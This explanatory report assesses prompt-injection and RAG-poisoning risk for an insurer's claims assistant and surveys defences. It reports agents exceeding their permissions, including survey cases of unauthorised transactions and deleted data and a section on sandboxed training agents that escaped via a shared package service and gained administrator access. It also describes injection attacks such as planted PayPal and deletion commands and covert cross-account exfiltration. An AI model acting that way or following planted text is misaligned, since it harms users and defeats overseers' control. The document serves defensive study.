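EchoLeak and CodeWall's break-in at Lilli were both demonstrations, although CodeWall attacked a live system. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes another demonstration, by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container, a sealed-off environment that belongs to that user's account. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where any container could attach notes to an item and read the notes that others had left.

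Check Point's researchers used the notes to pass hidden messages between accounts. The attacker first had to give the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check the notes during its next reply. ChatGPT then followed the instructions it found there, collected emails from the victim's connected Gmail account and left them in the notes for the attacker, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since blocked this method. As in EchoLeak, the model followed planted text and an ordinary flaw let the data out, in this case a shared store that undermined the separation between accounts.

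Some demonstrations use targets that are much easier to exploit than a commercial product. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test of an email summariser. The team set its criteria for success in advance, then ran both ordinary emails and emails with hidden instructions through the system. The summariser followed the hidden instructions every time. But it had no safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often the same emails would get past a product with filters.

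Most of the evidence on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false fact or instruction that an assistant stores and acts on weeks later, also comes from researchers. In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says attackers haven't yet adopted the technique widely, which gives firms time to prepare.

### Instructions planted on web pages

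The public web is the easiest place to look for attempted attacks. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Most of the matches were harmless, and many came from articles that quoted injections to explain them. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fit its page, and people reviewed the results.

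Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as a request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or leave the site alone. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites contained commands for AI assistants to delete files on their users' computers. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work. It also found little use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

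Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, they would triple in a year. But Google's post doesn't give the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and the post doesn't say whether the researchers adjusted for that.

In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live pages that the company found by searching for four stock phrases. One page instructs AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and spells out each step. Another directs them to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete what looks like a backup folder. Others seem less serious, including one that asks for a poem about corn and one that tells agents to repeat the word "cows". A page that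 asks for a secret key may be a puzzle, because it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise.

Sewani believes similar wording on several sites points to organised tools, but people may also have copied one another's jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

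*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the most determined attempt. A scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 injections telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page. The attacker made some of the text invisible, encoded other parts and repeated the message in several languages, so a filter that caught one version might have missed another. Unit 42 called this a "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer.

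Unit 42 describes twelve other cases, including attempts to make agents buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service and recommend a site impersonating a well-known betting platform. One of them is Forcepoint's PayPal page, so adding the two lists would count it twice. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 per cent). The figure for destroying data is less alarming than it sounds, because Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended rather than by what happened. A hidden instruction to delete a database gets the highest rating even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete.

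Each company's method left gaps:

| Study | Where the researchers looked | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A monthly archive of public, mostly static pages | Most social media, pages behind logins, injections with unusual wording |
| Sewani (Forcepoint) | Live public pages containing any of four stock phrases | Injections worded in any other way |
| Unit 42 | Web pages that Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring picked up | Sites outside that monitoring, and attacks that don't use a web page |

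Researchers who scan web pages also can't tell whether an AI system has read a page and followed the instructions on it, and they can't see private mailboxes. All three studies would have missed an email like the one in EchoLeak, which read as an ordinary message to an employee. The insurer's main exposure is its claims mailbox, so the low quality of attempts on the public web is little reassurance.

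### Criminal tools for email and documents

Criminal forums offer some evidence about those other routes. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on the tools in August but drew on Proofpoint's work, so it is not independent evidence.

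The calendar tool exploits email software that adds invitations to people's calendars before they accept them. When an assistant summarises the meeting, it also reads the instructions in the agenda, which tell it to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Another tool hides a command to forward spreadsheets inside an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, found nothing wrong with the document. An insurer would struggle to avoid files like this, because claimants routinely attach PDFs.

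Proofpoint calls the tools' techniques experimental and doubts whether an assistant would process text from the part of the PDF where one tool puts it. The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that anyone has used a tool successfully. Proofpoint had not yet seen attackers use this kind of hidden text regularly or on a large scale.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses can connect it to other systems, including their customer records in Salesforce. These connections rely on OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program use an account on another without the password. Anyone who steals a token has the same access until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

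Google's threat researchers report that an attacker they call UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to get into customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025), the attacker systematically exported corporate data and looked especially for secrets, such as keys to cloud services, that could open further systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

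Google first reported the theft on 26 August as an attack on Salesforce data. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the product as compromised, so a firm that had replaced only its Salesforce token would have had to replace the others too.

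The breach is a confirmed loss, but 700 is the number of organisations that might have been affected, not of proven thefts. The attacker used stolen tokens and didn't need to deceive Drift's model, so the breach is not evidence that prompt injection works. A thief could have done the same with tokens from a scheduling or marketing tool that contained no AI. SecurityWeek also reports that the attacker didn't exploit a flaw in the core Salesforce platform.

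The case still matters to firms that deploy LLM systems, because a chat agent becomes more useful as its owner connects it to more data, and each connection gives the supplier another token that a thief could steal. The insurer could secure its own servers and still lose claims records through its supplier, but it could limit what data each token can access. A token that could read only new enquiries would have given the thief far less than one that could read every customer's record.

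Like the previous case, the attacks on Langflow support the view that ordinary security failures cause most of the damage, at least in attacks that investigators have confirmed.

In some other breaches in the news, AI was only the attacker's tool. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromise 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. In *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Help Net Security, 2026), an agent reportedly logged in to a company's network, found a flaw, altered personal records and reached invoices. Spain's data protection authority was relying on the company's own notification and warned that further analysis was needed. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a wider move by attackers towards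 industrial-scale use of generative models.

These cases make it more urgent to fix ordinary flaws, because an attacker with an agent can find them faster, as CodeWall's agent did at McKinsey. They don't show that deploying an LLM is dangerous, since the insurer would face the same attackers if it had never built an assistant.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm when nobody attacks them. Help Net Security reports that in 2026, misconfigured or poorly contained tests at AI laboratories reached outside organisations' systems. Most of the evidence about ordinary deployers comes from surveys that security companies conducted or paid for.

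ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Security, which sells security for AI agents and the interfaces they use. Among respondents, 49.8 per cent had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an action in the past year that was not "intended, expected, or authorized". More than half of this group reported an unauthorised call or transaction involving an outside service, and more than four in ten said an agent had changed or deleted data.

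Much of that result may come from respondents who only suspected that an agent had misbehaved. When Salt asked about unauthorised or misconfigured servers for the Model Context Protocol, 33 per cent of respondents had found one, but 54 per cent had confirmed or suspected one. If the main figure includes the same proportion of confirmed cases, only about 30 per cent of respondents had confirmed that an agent misbehaved.

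EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 65 per cent had seen agents act outside their intended scope, 29 per cent reported a measurable effect on the organisation, and 35.6 per cent had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. The last two figures add up to almost exactly 65, so the headline figure probably includes the near-misses. If so, more than half of the firms that had seen agents act out of scope stopped the problem before it did material harm.

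Both definitions cover unintended actions as minor as sending a claimant the same letter twice and as serious as paying the wrong person £5,000. They also don't exclude actions caused by an attacker. If an instruction planted in an email made the claims assistant pay a false claim and nobody found the email, the insurer would report an unauthorised action and might blame the model. The Cloud Security Alliance survey's figure for agent-related incidents has the same problem. These figures can't be used as a count of attacks, though they may include some.

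### Few confirmed attacks and few ways to detect them

A sceptic could fairly conclude that security companies and journalists have exaggerated the danger of prompt injection. More than three years after Willison named it, Google searched billions of pages and found that most prompt injections were pranks, self-promotion or amateur experiments. The Drift and Langflow attackers used conventional methods. Proofpoint acknowledged in July 2026 that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than attacks in the wild. The companies that publish warnings about it also sell security products.

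Criminals may also be holding back because, as Proofpoint suggests, they have little incentive to change methods while deceiving people remains so effective. A fraudster who can get a false claim paid by telephoning a handler doesn't need to learn how to fool the handler's software. Google adds that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an injection had worked. On this view, an insurer with a limited budget should spend it on staff training and secure databases before defending against hidden text in emails.

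That argument is stronger as an account of the past than as a forecast, because it depends on assistants being poor targets, and deployers are making them more worthwhile to attack. Once the claims assistant can approve payments without a handler, a fraudster has a reason to study it. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because newer systems can do more for an attacker and because attackers are using AI to lower their costs.

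The record may also be thin because few deployers could recognise a successful attack. Only 12.5 per cent of the respondents in ITPro's report on the Salt survey could consistently trace what all their agents did, from first instruction to outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Mascellino reports that just over 46 per cent of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a full record of an agent's activity over the past 30 days, and that 47 per cent had no reliable list of their agents. Both sponsors benefit from such findings, although the respondents were reporting their own organisations' shortcomings.

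Prompt injection leaves few of the signs that security teams look for. Kasabji told ITPro that after an attack on an assistant's memory, there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account. Similarly, if an assistant paid a false claim, the payment would look like a routine approval in the log.

Still, the more attacks succeed, the less likely it is that poor detection has kept them all from the public. Suppose that deployers notice one successful attack in eight (the share of Salt's respondents who can trace their agents) and that one noticed attack in ten becomes public. Each successful attack then has a 1.25 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that the public had heard of none would be about 53 per cent after 50 successful attacks and about 0.2 per cent after 500. The rates are guesses, but they suggest that poor detection could easily hide scattered thefts and would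 be unlikely to hide a large wave of them.

Some losses also come to light without good logs. Stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts, and criminals who steal data in bulk often try to sell it or demand a ransom. Poor detection is a more convincing explanation for the absence of reports of small leaks, such as a claimant using the insurer's assistant to learn about a neighbour's medical history. Nothing goes missing, so the neighbour and the insurer may never find out.

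## Whether research defences hold in production systems

Deployers publish very little about attacks on their own systems, so a firm choosing a defence has to rely mostly on research. But researchers rarely get access to the systems they want to protect. An insurer, for example, won't give outsiders its policy files, permission settings or supplier's filters, and attacking its live assistant without consent could harm claimants and break the law. Researchers therefore run their tests on a simplified copy, usually built from a public document collection, a freely available search model and an LLM.

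The copy may lack a safeguard that would stop an attack on the production system, or a weakness that would let one through. EchoLeak, for example, depended on Microsoft services that fetched outside addresses, and a laboratory copy of a RAG assistant probably would not have included them. The insurer may waste some effort preparing for an attack that works only on the copy, or it may connect the payment system because it trusts a defence that fails in production.

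### PoisonedRAG and its assumptions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question by adding a few documents to its collection. The search must retrieve each planted document for that question, and the LLM must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Each document therefore has two parts, one written to get it retrieved and one to produce the wrong answer. When the attacker knows nothing about the search model, the first part is the question itself.

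The researchers took 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, whose collections held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, and planted five documents per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the LLM, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions. Five documents were enough because the LLM received only the five texts that the search ranked closest to the question, and on the first dataset 96 per cent of those were the attacker's. When the search returned more than five texts, the attack succeeded less often, because genuine documents reached the model too.

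The result therefore depends on several assumptions, which fit the claims assistant to different degrees:

| What the test assumed | The claims assistant |
|---|---|
| The attacker can add documents to the collection | True of emails and their attachments, but not of policy wordings |
| The attacker knows the question in advance | Partly true, because handlers ask similar questions about every claim |
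| The question has one short, factual answer | True of the amount of a policy's excess, but not of whether a claim is genuine |
| The model receives five texts and the attacker plants five | Depends on the product's settings |
| The search ranks whole texts once, by similarity | Often false, because many products split documents and re-rank the results |

Other assumptions made the attack harder, because the attacker couldn't read the collection or send questions to the LLM. The attack still succeeded 79 to 93 per cent of the time after the researchers reworded the questions. It succeeded less often against more elaborate systems, at 73 to 87 per cent for two advanced RAG designs and 52 to 72 per cent for an agent that ran its own searches.

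Later researchers changed the assumptions and got mixed results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports an attack that outperforms earlier ones. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions, although advanced RAG systems and agents remained susceptible.

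*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on a system closer to a commercial product, which split documents into chunks and used a second model to re-rank the search results. PoisonedRAG's basic test had neither step. The attack succeeded 84 to 93 per cent of the time with search alone, across three datasets and six LLMs, but only 12 to 17 per cent of the time with the extra steps. Splitting a planted document can separate the parts that make it work, and the re-ranking model ranks passages higher when they answer the question by themselves.

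Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the fuller system, and it succeeded more than 88 per cent of the time. Four published defences reduced that only to between 65 and 86 per cent. The low figure of 12 to 17 per cent measured how an old attack performed on a system it wasn't designed for, so it is not good evidence that an insurer's ordinary search software has nearly solved the problem.

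Even the fuller system was very different from a commercial one. Its chunks were at most 512 characters, or about 85 words, which is shorter than many policy clauses. Without any attack, it answered only 38 to 58 per cent of the questions correctly, which is too few for a sensible insurer to launch it.

### Filters that recognise the test material

Researchers have since used PoisonedRAG's method and its published documents to test many defences. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents. At least eight used documents that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do. Five more used documents with a different giveaway, such as repeated passages or an unusual length. A filter can score well on these tests by detecting the giveaway, which a real attacker could avoid.

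To see how much this mattered, they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's documents and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93 per cent of them, but the share missed by RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt for the test, rose from 19 to 76 per cent. In another test, they padded planted medical documents to the normal length, and the share missed by the first stage of the TrustRAG filter rose from zero to 83 per cent.

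Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents that a filter wrongly blocks) at the setting the defence would use in practice. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard blocked about 10 per cent of harmless documents. If the claims assistant retrieves five harmless passages for each question, and the filter's mistakes are independent, it would lose at least one passage, possibly the exclusion that decides the claim, in about 40 per cent of questions. A filter that looks for contradictions between documents blocked 42 per cent of harmless documents, which would raise the share of affected questions to 93 per cent.

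The paper is a preprint, and a rebuilt filter may not perform exactly like the original. In six of the 21 evaluations, the published material didn't show how the researchers had made their planted documents. But deleting one sentence is a very simple change, and a filter that fails against it is unlikely to stop a determined fraudster.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and keeps adjusting the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions ran such attacks against 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually from tests against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence.

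The researchers wrote programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and then improved the attack. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks and the others against prompt injection.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions that tell the model to keep to its task or refuse harmful requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
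| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker shouldn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every test for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

In earlier tests, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The reported success rate against MetaSecAlign had been 2 per cent on the same benchmark where an adaptive attack reached 96 per cent. Human attackers did better than automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, one automated method succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

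The tests gave the attacker generous conditions, though. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break each defence, and didn't try to measure how hard it would be. They assumed a large computing budget, and when attacking the detectors, they saw each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A fraudster who emails the insurer may learn only whether the claim was paid. The researchers also used public benchmarks rather than firms' live systems, so their success rates don't show how often an attack would work against the claims assistant.

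A near-zero score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will hold. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted instructions Google found on the public web were crude. The insurer could reasonably buy a detector to catch such attacks, but having one isn't a reason to let the assistant approve larger payments. Unlike the agent design CaMeL, none of the 12 defences works mainly by restricting what a deceived model can do.

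### A public competition and a vendor's benchmark

A public competition is another way to get beyond fixed lists. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held on Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where security researchers competed for money by getting AI systems to break their rules. The organisers aimed for realistic deployment conditions and added successful attacks to public benchmarks during the contest, which helps keep the benchmarks up to date.

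In one example, a participant posing as an ordinary user persuaded an assistant, over several messages, to open another patient's medical records and disclose them. An insurer has reason to worry about a claimant doing the same. But in a real product, a records system that checked which patient was logged in would refuse the request even if the user had deceived the assistant. A competition that leaves out such checks measures how well the model keeps to its instructions, which is only part of what protects a production system.

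*FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, was designed to use more realistic tasks. It took long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and added attacks based on ones PromptArmor's researchers had discovered. An attack counted as successful if it led to a serious outcome such as stolen data or ransomware. Across the first 21 models tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 2.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.5, so the choice of model seems to matter a great deal.

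The tasks come from an outside benchmark, GDPval, but the vendor, PromptArmor, created the attacks, ran the tests and published the ranking. It has a commercial interest in showing that leading models are vulnerable to attacks that other tests miss. An insurer should want to see someone without such an interest reproduce the results before it relies on them.

Small differences near the top of the ranking may not be meaningful either. The published percentages are consistent with 210 trials per model, which would make 2.4 per cent equal to five successful attacks. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for that score and 2.9 for the next model's 4.3 per cent, so the order of the two could be due to chance.

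### More research on attacks than on defences

A deployer looking for a tested defence also has fewer papers to choose from. Of the 43 publications that Nouyep and colleagues analysed for their model of RAG security, 31 focused on attacks, nine on defences and three on general frameworks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers and found a similar emphasis. Data poisoning, the type of attack used in PoisonedRAG, alone made up 28.4 per cent of the literature, compared with 14.9 per cent for defence frameworks and 10.4 per cent for privacy preservation.

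The search method probably accounts for some of the imbalance in the smaller review. Nouyep and colleagues ran six title searches on one of their sources. Four named an attack and none named a defence, and those four produced 47 of the 67 results. A defence paper may mention an attack in its title, but many don't. Kumar and Sahaym found 21 evaluations of defences against planted documents alone, so the nine defence papers in the smaller review are not a complete count.

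The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern than the number of papers. Nouyep and colleagues list 72 ways to reduce the risks of RAG, but it is unclear how many have been properly tested. Many come from the defence sections of attack papers. PoisonedRAG has such a section, which tests a few existing defences and concludes that they are insufficient. Nouyep and colleagues also allow logical deduction as grounds for linking a measure to a risk, and researchers have already bypassed several of the measures. Five of the 41 risks have no listed remedy, and three of those concern the answer the user receives.

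One person did the sorting, and the team hasn't checked the catalogue against production systems, so the exact counts may change. But there is good reason to expect some imbalance, because a single success demonstrates an attack, while no number of failed attacks can prove that a defence will always hold.

### What would make the results transfer

Researchers can run a more realistic test without real claimants' data. An insurer could give them a separate copy of its assistant that has invented claimants but keeps the real permission settings, the supplier's actual filters and the usual outdated and duplicate documents. A planted email would then have to get past the same obstacles as in the live system. The researchers could also measure what an attacker gained, such as one claimant's file or all of them.

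Where firms refuse, researchers could at least describe their test systems in a standard way. Nouyep and colleagues use six properties: the kind of data, who can add documents, exposure to the network, whether the system remembers conversations, where the LLM runs and whether it can take actions. In their catalogue, accepting documents only from internal sources reduces four poisoning risks. The insurer's prototype had that protection but lost it when the assistant began to read claimants' emails. From a description like this, the insurer would know that a defence tested on an internal collection may not suit the production version. The description helps less with very exposed systems, because 40 of the 41 risks still apply to the catalogue's example of a public shopping site.

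Better test systems won't help much if the attacks remain the same. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, and to publish their code so that others can try. They also want human testers to receive full details of the defence. A supplier that quotes a low attack success rate should therefore be able to say whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they made.

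The same results should show how well the system still does its job, because an assistant that rejects every email has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose the insurer receives 5,000 emails a week, of which five are malicious, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones but wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest. Each week it would block about 100 genuine emails to stop four or five attacks. Only about one in 23 blocked emails would be malicious, so after a few months the staff checking them might start releasing them without looking. A supplier could accurately advertise the 90 per cent without mentioning how many genuine emails the filter blocks.

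Deployers have information that no laboratory can produce and that public vulnerability databases rarely record. An insurer whose filter missed a planted email, for example, could share which safeguard failed, what access the assistant had, how the attack arrived and how staff noticed it. It could also report how many attempts failed, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Firms have reasons to keep quiet, including fear of embarrassment and legal claims. An industry body could ease those fears by removing firms' names before combining their reports. Some firms, however, couldn't reconstruct an attack from their logs.

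### The objection that sharing helps attackers

Attackers can also read research papers and incident reports, and the results for MELON show that details of a defence can help them. An automated attack on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret therefore made the attack less successful, but MELON gave deployers little protection even then.

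Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attack program, but argue that withholding the results would be more dangerous because firms would continue to deploy defences that only appear to work. Researchers have an incentive to argue this, since they benefit from publishing. However, Google searched the public web and found little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, which gives the argument some support, although the search couldn't cover email.

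The case for delaying disclosure is strongest when somebody can fix the problem. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before it published the advisory, and the delay protected customers with little downside. But a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions has no repair date, so a rule against disclosing it until it is fixed would leave deployers uninformed indefinitely.

Deployers can usually protect themselves without seeing the attack itself. The insurer could send the malicious email to its supplier and tell other insurers only that an attachment had passed a particular filter and reached an assistant with access to payments. Those insurers could then suspend their own assistants' access to payments the same day. A fraudster who saw the warning would also learn which filter to try, so the supplier should hear first, but the other insurers shouldn't have to wait until the supplier has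 a perfect fix.

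## System designs that limit the damage

Designers can assume that some hostile text will get past the filters meant to keep it away from the model, and that the model will follow it. They can then use ordinary software to restrict what happens next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes doing this with a separate checking program, which security engineers call a reference monitor. The monitor must cover every route to a protected file or payment, because an attacker will look for one it misses. It should also apply fixed rules instead of consulting another LLM, which an attacker could manipulate as well.

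Fixed rules are also easier to improve than a trained filter. The insurer can remove an action from the permitted list without allowing anything the list already excluded, but if it retrains a filter to catch one attack, it can't be sure that the filter still catches the others.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

In permission-aware retrieval, the search software checks who is asking and removes any passage that person isn't allowed to read before sending the results to the model. The model can't reveal a passage it never received, whereas it may fail to follow an instruction to keep a file confidential. Ammann and colleagues list access limits as a defence against leaks from the document collection and against planted documents. They don't list access limits as a defence against an attacker who reconstructs text from stolen embeddings, or against exposure of the passages while the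 system converts them to embeddings or sends them to the LLM.

The search index also needs up-to-date copies of the files' permissions. If the index updates once a night, a handler who changes teams at noon keeps the old access until that night's update. The permission check doesn't help when the person asking is entitled to the data, as in EchoLeak. When the claims assistant processes an email automatically, nobody is logged in, so the insurer has to decide whose permissions apply. The safe choice is the claimant's, but anyone can forge a sender's address, so the software needs better proof of identity, such as a login to the customer website, before it opens a file.

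Source labels record where each passage came from. The model can ignore a label in its prompt, but if the surrounding software keeps and checks the labels, it can enforce rules, such as blocking payments to any account number taken from an email. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a proposal from the security company SentinelAI, Tallam and Miller (2025) recommend labelling uploaded documents so that nothing in them can trigger an irreversible action without special authorisation. But the insurer will need exceptions, because a claimant's new address has to come from the claimant, and an attacker can try to qualify for one. A digital signature may prove that an invoice came from a particular garage, but not that the invoice is honest. Labels also become less useful once an LLM has combined several passages.

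Least-privilege credentials limit the damage if another check fails. Instead of using one service account for everything, the insurer can give each job its own read-only token, which opens one claim's file and expires after a few minutes. The hard part is deciding which permissions each job needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can list the necessary permissions in advance because an app does a fixed set of things, whereas users can ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything. The claims assistant is closer to the phone app, so narrow credentials should be more practical for it than for a general office assistant.

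The insurer can also list the tools that the assistant may call and the outside addresses it may contact, and have software refuse everything else. This works only if the people who write the list understand what each entry can do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran without asking a command that checks whether a server is reachable. That command first looks up the server's name, and the lookup could carry a secret to an attacker. Entries that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that may only find and move files. An attacker could get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

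Isolated execution confines the agent, or the code it writes, to an environment with few outside connections. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating in separate sandboxes could all reach one service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents used it to communicate with one another and to send internet requests that their sandboxes should have prevented. They compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without direction from an outside attacker. The sandboxes blocked direct connections but left the agents able to act through the shared service. Even a well-built sandbox has to return results, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent analysing a database can leak information through them.

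### Human approval

A person can notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, so many designs require human approval before an agent does anything consequential. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider approval a light burden for someone reviewing an email on a desktop screen, but a heavier one for someone using a voice assistant. Some requests are also hard to judge. Most users can't tell whether a computer command is safe, and an attacker can hide stolen data in an outgoing email as characters that don't appear on the screen.

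Approval also becomes less reliable when people have to give it too often. Suppose a handler approves 200 requests a week and one in 1,000 is malicious. The handler will see a malicious request about once every five weeks, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. The paper on CaMeL, an agent design published in 2025, lists user fatigue among the design's limitations. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) adds that even cautious people make mistakes when they are tired, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Hunt's case is an anecdote, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about tired reviewers without measuring how many bad requests such reviewers approve. The insurer therefore has good reason to expect approval to become less reliable over time, but has no figure for how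 much.

One remedy is to ask less often. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels:

- Reading public or openly shared data needs only a quick automatic check.
- A change within the user's own workspace needs a simple confirmation if it involves untrusted data.
- A payment, an external email or another irreversible action needs full checks and stronger proof of the approver's identity.

The evidence for this comes from other access-control systems and doesn't include a test on an LLM agent. The insurer should also have ordinary software display the payee, amount and claim number from the request itself. If the handler sees only the model's summary, an attacker who manipulates the model can make a fraudulent payment look routine.

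### The Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, a simple test for deciding which agents need supervision. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, covered it together with the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes input that an attacker could control.
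- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, so it applies to attacks meant to get a false claim paid.

The production version of the claims assistant has all three properties. The insurer could remove the first by limiting the assistant to staff questions about trusted documents, as in the prototype. It could remove the second by letting the assistant answer claimants only from published policy wordings. Or it could remove the third by letting the assistant read emails and files and report to a handler, but not send messages or make payments.

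An agent that passes the test can still do harm. The assistant that only reports to a handler could repeat a planted falsehood, and the handler could act on it. The insurer also has to be careful about where a session ends. If the assistant saves a note about emails it read in one session, and uses that note to approve a payment in another, text from an attacker's email can reach the payment system even though each session had only two of the properties.

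### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current LLMs are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

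| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong permitted action, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading outside data | Change the content that a step handles |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
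| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before anything reads outside data | Falsify the data that the program handles |
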